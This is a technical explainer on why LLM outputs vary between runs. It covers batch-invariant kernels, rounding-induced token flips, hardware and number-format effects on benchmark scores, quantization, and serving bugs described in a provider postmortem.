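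The sums in attention can also be too long for one core to finish quickly, so kernels split them across several cores. A standard kernel divides the text evenly among the cores that are free, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 under one load and two pieces of 500 under another. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. With a size of 256, 1,000 tokens are always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

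### Does the fix work?

Thinking Machines tested these kernels by repeating an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of Qwen3-235B had produced 80 different texts about Richard Feynman. Each text was 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times, so two runs chosen at random had less than an 8 percent chance of matching. With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 runs produced the same text.

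Xin and colleagues tested the effect of load more directly. They ran the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K under greedy decoding with 8 requests at a time, then 64, then all at once. With SGLang's default settings, Qwen3-30B-A3B's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. Llama-3.1-70B's text changed on 484 and its final answer on 16. Overall accuracy hardly moved. In SGLang's deterministic mode, which uses batch-invariant kernels, no text changed. The model, chips and software were the same throughout, so the load must have caused the changes.

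SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program, both offer such a mode but leave it off by default. Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tested an early version of vLLM's mode for *Batch-invariance*, a student seminar report, and found that none of the small models they tried were batch-invariant with it. Xin and colleagues later tested both programs' modes on two larger models, and the modes passed every test.

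vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the program's own documentation, still described the feature as a beta version in late 2026, but support has widened. An earlier edition of the page from vLLM required an Nvidia chip of the H100 generation or newer. The later one also covers older Nvidia chips and some from AMD and Intel, and lists dozens of models that have passed its tests.

Both modes also work above temperature zero if the seed is fixed. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the default seed is 42, and users can get several different but repeatable replies by giving each request its own seed. However, Xin and colleagues found that seeded samples changed in all 20 of their tests when one other request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p. The samples stayed the same when every request used plain temperature sampling.

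### What does determinism cost?

Thinking Machines measured how long vLLM took to produce 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each with Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The default version took 26 seconds, and the first deterministic version took 55. An improved attention kernel cut the deterministic time to 42 seconds, which is 62 percent longer than the default. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average slowdown of 34 percent for SGLang's deterministic version, which builds on the same kernels.

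Later measurements vary widely. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24 to 36 percent fewer tokens per second than its default mode when working through a fixed set of requests. The deterministic mode also slows down requests that don't need determinism, because the whole batch goes through the same kernels. With 11 requests running, throughput fell from 931 tokens per second in the default mode to about 415 when just one request had to be deterministic.

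Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's deterministic mode took 88.4 milliseconds to generate one more token for each of 32 requests, compared with 19.4 milliseconds by default. Most of the increase came from matrix multiplication and very little from RMSNorm. Xin and colleagues report that the time per token was 1.6 to 6.3 times the default in SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times in vLLM's, depending on the load. The highest figures come from overloaded servers, where requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could handle them, so the queue kept growing. Both groups were presenting faster methods of their own, so these comparisons are not neutral, but they leave little doubt that the standard deterministic modes can slow generation considerably.

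Detent, a system by Xin and colleagues, keeps most of the fast kernels. They observe that many of these kernels are already batch-invariant individually, and that results change because the server switches between kernels, or between settings of the same kernel, as the batch changes. Detent fixes the few values that determine this choice, which are tuned in advance for the expected traffic. It takes 4 to 17 percent longer per token than the default, and can be much slower if the traffic differs from what was expected.

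Zhao and colleagues instead keep the batch size fixed, because most kernels then give the same result wherever a request sits in the batch. Their system processes each prompt alone, then generates tokens in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy entries. It handled 15 to 324 percent more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. With only a few requests, however, most of the computation goes into the dummy entries, and the advantage disappears.

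Gond and colleagues generate tokens quickly first and check them afterwards. A second pass recomputes a fixed number of tokens at a time, always adding numbers in the same order. If a token differs, the system keeps everything before it, substitutes the token from the second pass and continues from there. Even when every request had to be deterministic, the system regenerated at most 11 percent of the tokens because of mismatches. Requests that don't need determinism skip the check. Zhao and colleagues describe a refinement, MarginGate, that checks only where the margin is small enough for rounding to change the chosen token.

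Developers can also plan for batch invariance from the start. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's report on its model, describes batch-invariant kernels for the whole model. By the developer's own assessment, the overhead of batch-invariant token generation is negligible.

### What batch invariance does not cover

Batch invariance stops other requests from affecting the output on a given system. The output can still change if the system changes. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in chip type, kernel version, number format and number of chips from their guarantee.

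Different types of GPU have different instructions for multiplying matrices, and the software picks different kernels to suit them. By contrast, separate chips of the same type gave identical results in the EigenAI test and in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made the order of addition depend only on the size of the matrices. The model's linear layers, which do most of its matrix multiplication, then gave identical bits on three generations of Nvidia chips. For a complete model to give identical bits, attention and the other operations that involve sums need the same treatment.

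The number of chips matters too, because large models often don't fit on one and have to be split. Under tensor parallelism, several GPUs each hold part of every layer's weights. For some layers, each GPU computes part of a sum, and the GPUs then add their partial results. If one GPU adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right, rounding to three significant digits after each step, it gets 1000. If two GPUs take two numbers each, they get 1010, as two cores did in the earlier example.

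Zhang and colleagues measured this by running each prompt in 12 settings, combining 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs with batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They used sampling rather than greedy decoding, but they fixed the seeds, so any differences still came from the arithmetic. By default, Qwen3-8B produced 12 different texts for each AIME'24 mathematics problem, one per setting. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to 7.87.

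Their explanation of which settings still differed accounts for a number close to 8. With one or two GPUs, the batch size no longer mattered, so each GPU count gave one text. With four or eight GPUs, all three batch sizes could still give different texts, for a total of up to 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8. Two GPUs are probably safe because they have only two partial results to combine, and a + b equals b + a even in floating-point arithmetic. With four or more, the order matters. vLLM has since fixed the order in which GPUs combine their results, except for a few unusual layer sizes. This makes the result independent of the batch for a given number of GPUs, but four GPUs can still give a different result from eight.

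To get that agreement, Zhang and colleagues arranged the additions in a fixed tree. Four numbers are always added as (a + b) + (c + d), whether one GPU does the whole sum or two GPUs each do one bracket. With these kernels added, the model gave the same text for each problem in all 12 settings, and the same was true of the three other models they tested. In a separate speed test with Qwen3-8B on four GPUs, the combined method took 22 to 63 percent longer than the default.

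Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to rounding differences. Each token passes through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, which a router selects by score. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can send the token to a different one, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Batch invariance prevents this on a fixed system because the router receives exactly the same numbers every time. With batch invariance, all 1,000 texts from Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, matched. The router's scores can still change if the type or number of chips changes.

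In some systems, other requests in the batch also affect the calculation itself, so fixing the order of addition is not enough. Some mixture-of-experts designs limit how many tokens from a batch each expert can process, so other users' tokens can take the available places. Xin and colleagues give another example, from the 8-bit number format FP8. To fit values into 8 bits, some systems multiply the whole batch by a common factor that depends on its contents, so one user's request can change how coarsely the computer rounds another's values. Using a separate factor for each token, or one set in advance, avoids this.

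## When does a rounding difference grow, and when does it disappear?

Rounding differences usually change the logits but rarely change the chosen token. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) measured both effects in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. They generated up to 128 tokens per prompt under greedy decoding, one token at a time. Then they recomputed the same tokens using mathematically equivalent methods that round differently, such as processing several tokens in one pass. Rounding shifted the leading candidates' scores relative to one another at 53 to 79 percent of tokens, depending on the method, but changed the top candidate at less than 1 percent.

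### How large a difference changes a token?

Suppose token a has the highest logit in one greedy run, and let Δ be the amount by which each logit differs in a second run. Leaving exact ties aside, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, show that the second run picks a different token exactly when some token b satisfies

Δ(b) − Δ(a) > z(a) − z(b)

The right-hand side is the gap between the two tokens' logits in the first run, which is the margin if b is the runner-up. If rounding raises both logits by the same amount, however large, the left-hand side is zero and the choice stays the same.

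In the example from Yuan and colleagues, a small numerical difference was enough to make one run continue with "know" and another with "have". The last two columns below show each token's lead over "need", the third candidate, calculated from their probabilities.

| Token | Probability, run 1 | Probability, run 2 | Lead in logits, run 1 | Lead in logits, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% | 2.75 | 2.62 |
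| have | 43.91% | 46.65% | 2.63 | 2.62 |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% | 0 | 0 |

The lead of "have" hardly changed, while the lead of "know" fell by about 0.125. This is the smallest change possible for a BF16 logit between 16 and 32, because the format has 128 evenly spaced values in that range. The logits are unpublished, but all the gaps in the table are close to multiples of 0.125, so one logit probably moved by one step, which removed the margin.

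Khan and R found the same pattern on a larger scale. They compared three other ways of running the model with the original and found 296 texts that differed from it. At the first differing token, the original run's top two logits were never more than 0.375 apart, or three BF16 steps. The median gap was one step, and in 39 percent of cases the two were exactly tied. Across all tokens the median gap was 3.12, far too large for such small rounding differences to reverse.

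Tokens that flip don't seem to have larger rounding errors than tokens that don't, although a larger error could also cause a flip. Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama-1.1B on 100 GSM8K problems in both BF16 and FP16, and the two texts differed for 59 of them. At the tokens where the texts split, the error accumulated through the model's layers averaged 1.02, compared with 1.14 at matched tokens in the texts that agreed. The average margin was 0.039 at the splits and 5.733 at the matched tokens. Some difference in margin is inevitable, since a token can flip only if its margin is small enough, so it is more informative that the error was no larger at the splits.

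Widening the margins is a more direct test. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, trained a model with a penalty for small margins. Changes in the batch then caused 35 percent fewer flips, and the share of GSM8K texts that diverged fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent. Accuracy also fell, by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The remaining flips had a median margin of 0.125, so the training made near ties rarer but no less likely to flip.

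### A formula for the chance of a flip

If rounding errors were random and independent, the margin would determine the probability of a flip. Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, derives it for two tokens:

P(flip) = Φ(−m / (σ√2))

Here m is the margin, σ is the standard deviation of the error in each logit, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.026, the typical difference per logit that Du and colleagues measured between BF16 and FP16, the formula gives a 50 percent chance of a flip for a tie, 9 percent for a margin of 0.05, and 0.03 percent for a margin of 0.125.

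Yashwanth tested the formula by multiplying random matrices on a GPU, running each input once alone and once in a batch of 16. The formula predicted that in BF16 a different one of the 1,024 outputs would become the largest in 1.36 percent of 10,000 trials, but this never happened. Yashwanth concludes that the errors are correlated, so they tend to move the outputs together and preserve their order.

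The evidence that errors in different outputs are correlated is weak. It rests on a measure of how much they vary together, which was 9 percent in BF16 and 47 percent in FP16. But with 1,024 outputs and only 10,000 trials, independent normal errors of equal size would give about 89 percent by chance.

A simpler explanation is that BF16 is coarse enough to produce exact ties. The formula gives every tie a 50 percent chance of flipping, but if rounding leaves both tied values unchanged, the program picks the same one again. Ties in 2.7 percent of the trials would account for all the predicted flips. The test used only a single multiplication with random numbers, and trained models do flip.

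### Two runs with the same seed

Sampling adds random noise to the logits, so a rounding difference can change which token is chosen even when the margin is wide. How often this happens depends on whether the two runs share a seed.

Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Two independent draws disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent. If two runs share a seed and rounding raises the first token's probability from 0.90 to 0.91 in one of them, they disagree for only 1 percent of seeds, the ones that select the first token at 0.91 but not at 0.90.

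With two possible tokens at temperature 1, a small change d in the margin shifts a probability p by about p(1 − p)d. This is also how often the shared-seed runs disagree. Independent draws disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so sharing a seed reduces disagreement by a factor of 2/d. For a change of one BF16 step, d is 0.125 and the factor is 16:

| Probabilities | Independent draws | Same seed, margin changed by 0.125 |
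|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 18% | 1.1% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 2.0% | 0.12% |

Under greedy decoding, rounding would never change the chosen token in the last two rows, where the margins are 2.2 and 4.6. In the first row it could change the token every time, if the tie-breaking rule picks one token and rounding then favours the other. Greedy decoding therefore concentrates the risk in a few tokens, while sampling with a fixed seed spreads it thinly over many. These figures are calculated, not measured, but they are compatible with the match rate of over 98 percent that Karvonen and colleagues found with a shared seed.

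### From one token to a whole text

If each token flips with probability q, independently of the others, then all n tokens stay the same with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.001, about 37 percent of 1,000-token texts would be identical in two runs. At 10,000 tokens, a normal length for a reasoning model's output, only about one text in 22,000 would be identical.

Khan and R measured how divergence grows with length when Qwen3-0.6B used speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by guessing several tokens and checking them in one pass. Of 150 texts, 32 percent had diverged from the original by token 64 and 60 percent by token 128. A constant risk per token would have given 54 percent by token 128, so assuming constant risk is roughly right for the average.

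It is less accurate for individual texts, because some contain many more near ties than others. About 41 percent of the texts changed on GSM8K arithmetic problems, compared with 78 percent on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions that the model answered with an explanation. The margin was 0.25 or less for 5.6 percent of the tokens on GSM8K and more than 10 percent on ARC.

More texts stay identical when flips are concentrated in some of them than when flips are spread evenly. Suppose half of all texts have no near ties and the other half have a flip rate of 0.002 per token. The average rate is 0.001, but 57 percent of 1,000-token texts stay identical, compared with 37 percent if every text had the average rate. The measurements on GSM8K suggest a similar effect, though the samples are small. On one set of 42 problems, Khan and R found a flip rate of 0.007 per token, which would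 change 59 percent of 128-token texts if it applied evenly. On a separate set of 73 problems, only 41 percent changed.

Rounding differences are much less likely to flip a near tie in a finer number format. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring FP32 values are 65,536 times closer together than neighbouring BF16 values. Yuan and colleagues ran the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the MATH500 problems with 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The outputs differed across these combinations for more than 90 percent of the problems in BF16 but only 2.2 percent in FP32, where they also tended to diverge later. They also found that the top two tokens in reasoning models often had nearly equal probabilities, which adds to the risk of divergence from these models' long outputs.

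### What remains after both runs choose the same token

If a rounding difference doesn't change which token is chosen, both runs add the same token to the text and pass it to the next step. The token doesn't carry the difference forward, but the difference can remain in the cached values for earlier tokens.

During speculative decoding, Khan and R had the software recompute every token with a margin of 0.375 or less by the original one-token-at-a-time method. Although every first divergence had a margin in that range, 58 of 100 texts still differed from the original, compared with 61 without the check. The recomputation used cached values from speculative decoding, which carried their own rounding differences. When the software also recomputed the cached values for all the generated tokens, every text matched.

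Extra precision in the wrong place can also make agreement worse. Du and colleagues recomputed the last step before the logits in FP32, but only where the margin was below 0.001. This raised the share of TinyLlama texts that matched between BF16 and FP16 from 41 to 63 percent. Also recomputing one earlier operation lowered the share to 44 percent. Making each run more accurate doesn't guarantee that both compute the same numbers.

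Once a token flips, the rest of the two texts can be very different. Of the 59 TinyLlama texts that differed between formats, 24 ended up with different lengths. The average difference in length was 34 tokens and the largest was 236.

### Tokens that change the answer

Many flips change only the wording. Others occur at branching tokens, where the choice affects the final answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for these in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They went through one answer to each question token by token. Wherever another token had a probability of at least 5 percent, they substituted it and sampled 30 continuations. A second model extracted the final answers. This took about a million tokens for each original answer, so they used only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

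Some branching tokens were obvious. GPT-3.5, when asked about a film actress born on 19 June 1972, leaned towards the correct answer, Robin Tunney, until it wrote the name Mia Sara at token 34. After that, nearly all continuations gave the wrong answer. A less obvious case came from a GSM8K problem, where the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

The share of answers with at least one sudden change of this kind ranged from zero on a coin-flip task to 63 percent on a task of joining the last letters of names, and was 27 percent on GSM8K. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance of sampling a whole answer without drawing a token that greatly changes the likely outcome. Their average for each of the seven tasks was between 13 and 33 percent.

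These estimates may exaggerate the instability. Bigelow and colleagues weighted each continuation by its probability, although sampling already produces likely continuations more often. With only 30 continuations, one or two can dominate the estimate and make it jump from token to token.

Rounding also can't flip every branching token. In a physics question, GPT-3.5 assigned a probability of 54 percent to the digit 9 and 29 percent to the digit 8, and the choice decided the final answer. The margin between their log probabilities is 0.62, wider than at any first divergence that Khan and R observed. Sampling would often draw the 8, but an ordinary rounding difference would probably never produce it under greedy decoding.

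Rounding can change an answer only when a near tie falls on a branching token, which seems uncommon in short explanations. Khan and R compared 192 pairs of differing ARC texts in which both versions named an option, and the option changed in only two pairs. Longer chains of reasoning have more chances for this to happen.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives an example of how an ordinary token can cause a mistake under greedy decoding. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct began its solution to a word problem with "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, then left out the birthday host. After an edit that reduced the model's preference for common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma, included the host and got the right answer. The edit caused this change, but a rounding difference at the same place would have the same effect if the two tokens' scores were close enough.

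### Growth and loss inside the network

A rounding difference can also grow or vanish before it reaches the logits. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied this by adding a tiny vector to a model's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens. They compared the model's internal vectors with and without the change, up to the last one before the logits. The change was artificial rather than real hardware noise, but they could choose its size and direction.

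Islam and colleagues found that the early layers either eliminated a tiny disturbance completely or amplified it rapidly. They describe three regimes, depending on the size of the disturbance. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts from each of two datasets and GPT-OSS-20B on 10 from each. The datasets were TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions, and AdvBench, which has harmful requests. Most of the tests used FP32.

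The smallest disturbances fall in the stable regime, where rounding removes them and the final vector stays identical to the last bit. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Islam and colleagues measured how large a disturbance could be in each of 4,096 directions before the final vector changed. The limit averaged about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ and was similar even across directions to which the model should have very different sensitivities.

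The chaotic regime lies above this limit, and rounding errors dominate there. A disturbance of 10⁻¹⁰ grew enormously through the layers, by about the same amount whatever its direction. A disturbance of 0.1 fell in the signal-dominated regime, where rounding mattered little and the effect depended on the direction, broadly as the model's calculated sensitivities predict. The same pattern appeared in BF16 with larger disturbances and in the more precise FP64 format with smaller ones.

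Amplification factors in the chaotic regime can exceed a million even when the final vector moves very little, because the movement is divided by a tiny disturbance. On the AdvBench prompts, the final vector never moved by more than about 0.0001 in total, which is still a million times a disturbance of 10⁻¹⁰. As Islam and colleagues increased the disturbance to Llama-3.1-8B in tiny steps, most steps changed nothing and a few caused sudden jumps. A kitchen scale that displays whole grams behaves similarly. An extra milligram usually makes no difference, but occasionally it tips the display to the next gram, a change 1,000 times as large as its cause.

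### Is it chaos?

In mathematics, a chaotic system is one in which tiny differences grow exponentially, on average, as the system runs on. If two states start a distance d₀ apart, their distance after t steps is roughly

d(t) ≈ d₀ · e^(λt)

for as long as it remains small. The number λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and a bounded system with a positive exponent is usually considered chaotic. Islam and colleagues don't calculate one. It would also be hard to interpret for a single pass through a language model, which has a fixed number of layers, each with different weights, and then stops.

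One of their experiments suggests that the extreme sensitivity comes from rounding rather than from the function the model approximates. For a very small disturbance in the model's most sensitive direction, a single measurement gave an amplification factor above 900, although the calculated maximum was 615. When they added slight random noise to the input and averaged 100 passes, the estimate fell to about 600. "Chaos" should therefore be understood loosely here, as erratic behaviour at very small scales.

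These erratic changes rarely affect the chosen token. The average margins in the main tests were between 0.54 and 0.98, and in three of the four combinations of model and dataset they were unchanged to four decimal places. To find cases where the token did change, Islam and colleagues adjusted an input until its top two logits were almost equal, then varied it over a grid of points 10⁻¹⁰ apart. The top token differed between about 16 percent of neighbouring points, and the grid split into about 800 regions by top token.

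In the stable regime, a disturbed computation returns to exactly its original state because the number format has limited precision. This happens only for disturbances of around 10⁻¹⁰ in FP32, so it is not evidence that the model has learned to correct larger errors in its activations.

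## How much do hardware and number format change answers and scores?

Rounding rarely changes any given token, but a long answer has thousands of tokens and a test score combines many answers. Yuan and colleagues measured the combined effect by running four open models under greedy decoding in 12 settings, which varied the type of Nvidia chip (A100 or L40S), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests).

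All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two are reasoning models that learned from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They write a long chain of thought before answering, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answer more directly and had a limit of 2,048 tokens. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points, for the two mathematics tests.

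| Test | Number format | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | BF16 | 9.15 | 1.71 | 4.60 | 1.92 |
| AIME'24 | FP16 | 5.74 | 0 | 6.00 | 1.30 |
| AIME'24 | FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500 | BF16 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| MATH500 | FP16 | 1.12 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| MATH500 | FP32 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

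The other three tests were easy, medium and hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. On these, the standard deviation was between 0.4 and 2.3 points in BF16 and at most 0.8 in FP32.

The gap between the best and worst settings is larger than these figures. In the six settings with A100 chips, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME'24 problems in BF16. In FP32 it solved 13 every time.

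Answer length varied too. For the same model on AIME'24, the standard deviation of the number of tokens in the answer to each problem averaged about 9,190 in BF16, 5,990 in FP16 and zero in FP32. For Qwen2.5-7B in BF16 it was 211. Yuan and colleagues point out that this variation is a problem for research on making reasoning shorter, which relies on comparing answer lengths.

### Why long answers and a 30-question test scatter so much

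Even with greedy decoding, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points, almost the same as the 9.1 points that would result from marking each of the 30 questions right or wrong by a fair coin flip.

This is possible because the outputs diverge early. In BF16, the outputs for every AIME'24 problem differed across settings, and the first difference came at token 46 on average. That leaves thousands of tokens in which one solution can make a mistake that another avoids.

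Wang found that sampled answers have a U-shaped spread of difficulty, meaning that a model gets many problems almost always right or almost always wrong. With that spread, the expected standard deviation is about 6.4 points for a model that scores 45 percent on AIME'24, and 1.1 points for one that scores 87 percent on MATH500. The measured value on MATH500 was close to this, at 1.04 points. On AIME'24, the two reasoning models had standard deviations of 9.15 and 4.60 points, one above the expected value and one below. A standard deviation estimated from 12 settings is uncertain by about a fifth, so the widely cited figure of 9 points may be somewhat high by chance.

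Switching from BF16 to FP16, a slightly finer number format, doesn't help much when answers are this long. On AIME'24, FP16 delayed the first difference to about token 430 for both reasoning models, but every answer still diverged, and the Llama-based model's scores varied at least as much as in BF16. Qwen2.5-7B, which gives shorter answers, became much more stable.

The table also exaggerates the contrast between reasoning models and the others. Llama-3.1-8B solves only about 4 percent of AIME'24 problems, and a score can't vary much when the model fails nearly every problem. On MATH500, where all four models solve a good portion of the problems, the standard deviations in BF16 are much closer together.

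Even in FP32, some texts differ. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave different texts for 5.8 percent of MATH500 problems and 24 percent of the hard programming problems. The MATH500 figure comes from the study's detailed results; the main text incorrectly gives 2.2 percent.

### Do average scores shift, or only scatter?

Scores mostly shift in no consistent direction when the hardware or number format changes. In the A100 settings, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average score with greedy decoding was 2.2 points higher in BF16 than in FP32 on AIME'24, 1.5 points lower on the medium programming problems, and within a point of the FP32 score on the other three tests.

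Yuan and colleagues also sampled answers at temperature 0.7, with 64 answers per problem on AIME'24 and four on MATH500. Averaged over six settings, the BF16 and FP32 scores were never more than 1.2 points apart. This excludes Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, because its published BF16 scores repeat those of another model. The largest differences were both for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which scored 1.2 points lower in BF16 than in FP32 on AIME'24 and 1.0 points higher on MATH500.

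They conclude that numerical noise adds variance to sampled scores, so researchers who use BF16 may need more runs. Their figures only weakly support this. With 16 answers per AIME'24 problem, the scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across settings of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. Random sampling alone would give about 1.6 points. With 64 answers per problem, the standard deviation was lower in BF16 (0.4 points) than in FP32 (0.7).

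A more likely explanation is that the settings shared seeds. In FP32, a shared seed often reproduces the same answers. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 11.25 percent on AIME'24 in all six settings. In BF16, rounding makes runs with the same seed diverge, so they become more like independent samples. Changing the seed would produce similar scatter in both formats.

A repeatable score can also be unrepresentative. Under greedy decoding in FP32, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 43.3 percent on AIME'24 in every A100 setting, but it averaged about 54 percent with sampling.

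There is less evidence on larger models. Yuan and colleagues warn that models above 70 billion parameters may behave differently. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy hardly changed in the load test by Xin and colleagues, but that test used GSM8K, which needs much shorter answers than AIME'24, so accuracy could still vary more on harder problems.

### LayerCast and newer chips

Running a model entirely in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore developed LayerCast, which stores the weights of the linear layers in BF16 but does all the arithmetic in FP32. Just before the GPU uses a weight matrix, LayerCast makes a temporary FP32 copy of it. The conversion is exact because it only adds zero bits to the end of each number.

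LayerCast needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got the same AIME'24 score in all six A100 settings, and the standard deviation on MATH500 fell from 1.14 points to 0.11.

In 2026, Cooper and colleagues ran a similar experiment that added Nvidia's H100 to the two earlier chips. They used three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and four tests, again with greedy decoding. In BF16, the models produced different text on different chips for between 31 and 100 percent of the problems in each test. With LayerCast, they did so for at most 0.51 percent.

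They also measured why LayerCast works so well. A change of chip shifted the margin by a median of 0.063 in BF16, but only by 0.00002 to 0.00004 with LayerCast. For small values of x, the share of tokens with a margin below x was roughly ρx, where ρ lay between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model. If a change of chip shifts the margin by Δ, the chance of a flip at one token is then about

p = ½ · ρ · |Δ|

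The factor of one half is there because only a shift towards the runner-up can cause a flip. With ρ = 0.1, two 1,000-token texts have a 96 percent chance of differing at the typical BF16 shift and about a 0.1 percent chance at a shift of 0.00002. Cooper and colleagues used the full distributions instead of typical values, and their predicted rates were mostly close to the measured ones, with a median ratio of 1.5.

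The formula also implies that cutting rounding error tenfold cuts the number of flips about tenfold, but never to zero. With LayerCast, each type of chip still adds numbers in its own order, so results agree exactly only by chance. LayerCast also writes the temporary FP32 copies to memory and reads them back, which is slow.

Cooper and colleagues avoid both problems. Their kernels convert the weights inside the processor and add the numbers in a fixed order. They ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, and the texts matched across all three chips in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, the text for one of 1,319 problems differed because the attention kernel on the H100 still used a different order.

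Some differences that look like hardware noise come from differences in the prompt. The standard prompt for Llama-3.2 includes the current date, so a test that runs past midnight can give the model different prompts on different machines. Cooper and colleagues found that the date alone could change up to 37.6 percent of the texts, so they fixed it for their main tests.

### How closely do tokens match on other hardware?

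Karvonen and colleagues had a second machine recompute each token from the same preceding text and seed. They also measured how often the tokens matched under different setups. The reference setup was a single H200 chip running vLLM in BF16 at temperature 1. The table gives the percentage of tokens that matched when the machine that generated the text used a different setup.

| Difference from the reference | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
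|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| A100 instead of H200 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Four GPUs instead of one | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| Hugging Face software instead of vLLM | 99 | 99 | 95 |
| Weights in 8 bits (FP8) | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 92 | 92 | 93 |
| Different seed | 76 | 79 | 85 |

The first row isn't 100 percent for every model because the second machine processed each text in one pass instead of token by token, which changes the rounding. The last row is the right baseline for the others. It used unrelated random draws, and 76 to 85 percent of tokens still matched because one candidate usually has most of the probability.

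For the two smaller models, changing the chip, the number of GPUs or the software made almost no difference. Qwen3-30B-A3B was more sensitive, perhaps because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Karvonen and colleagues found the effect of the Hugging Face software on this model too large to count as ordinary noise and left it out of their main comparison.

### Compressed weights

The 8-bit and 4-bit rows show the effect of quantization, which means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values before scaling. Quantization changes the model in the same way for every request, so a quantized model can give the same answer every time on one machine and still give different answers from the original.

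The differences are much larger than those from rounding. If each token independently had a 99 percent chance of matching the original, about 37 percent of 100-token replies would be identical to the original. That share would fall to 5 percent at a 97 percent match rate and to almost none at 92 percent. Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a 4-bit model from the original with near certainty after 300 tokens.

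Counting how many final answers change requires comparing the original and compressed versions question by question, with enough repeated runs to separate the effect of compression from chance. A match rate doesn't give this count, and neither does an average score, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. Extreme compression can also lower the average score, as it did for the 2-bit version of Qwen3-8B.

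Users often don't know which version of a model they are getting. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B, using greedy decoding, and compared the replies with those from their own copy of the model. Groq's replies were close to the BF16 original's. Silicon Flow's were about as far from it as an 8-bit version's, and 8-bit is what the company advertised. Hyperbolic's, Cerebras's and DeepInfra's were further off, although that doesn't prove they were worse. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference.

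### Faults in the software

Ordinary rounding can change a token only when the top candidates are almost equally probable, but a fault can replace a token that is far more probable than any other. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that worsened its Claude models' replies in August and September 2025.

One bug sent short requests to servers set up for very long inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when it began on 5 August, and a routine change to how servers shared the load raised this to 16 percent in the worst hour. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users had repeated problems.

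Another bug sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. As a result, some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

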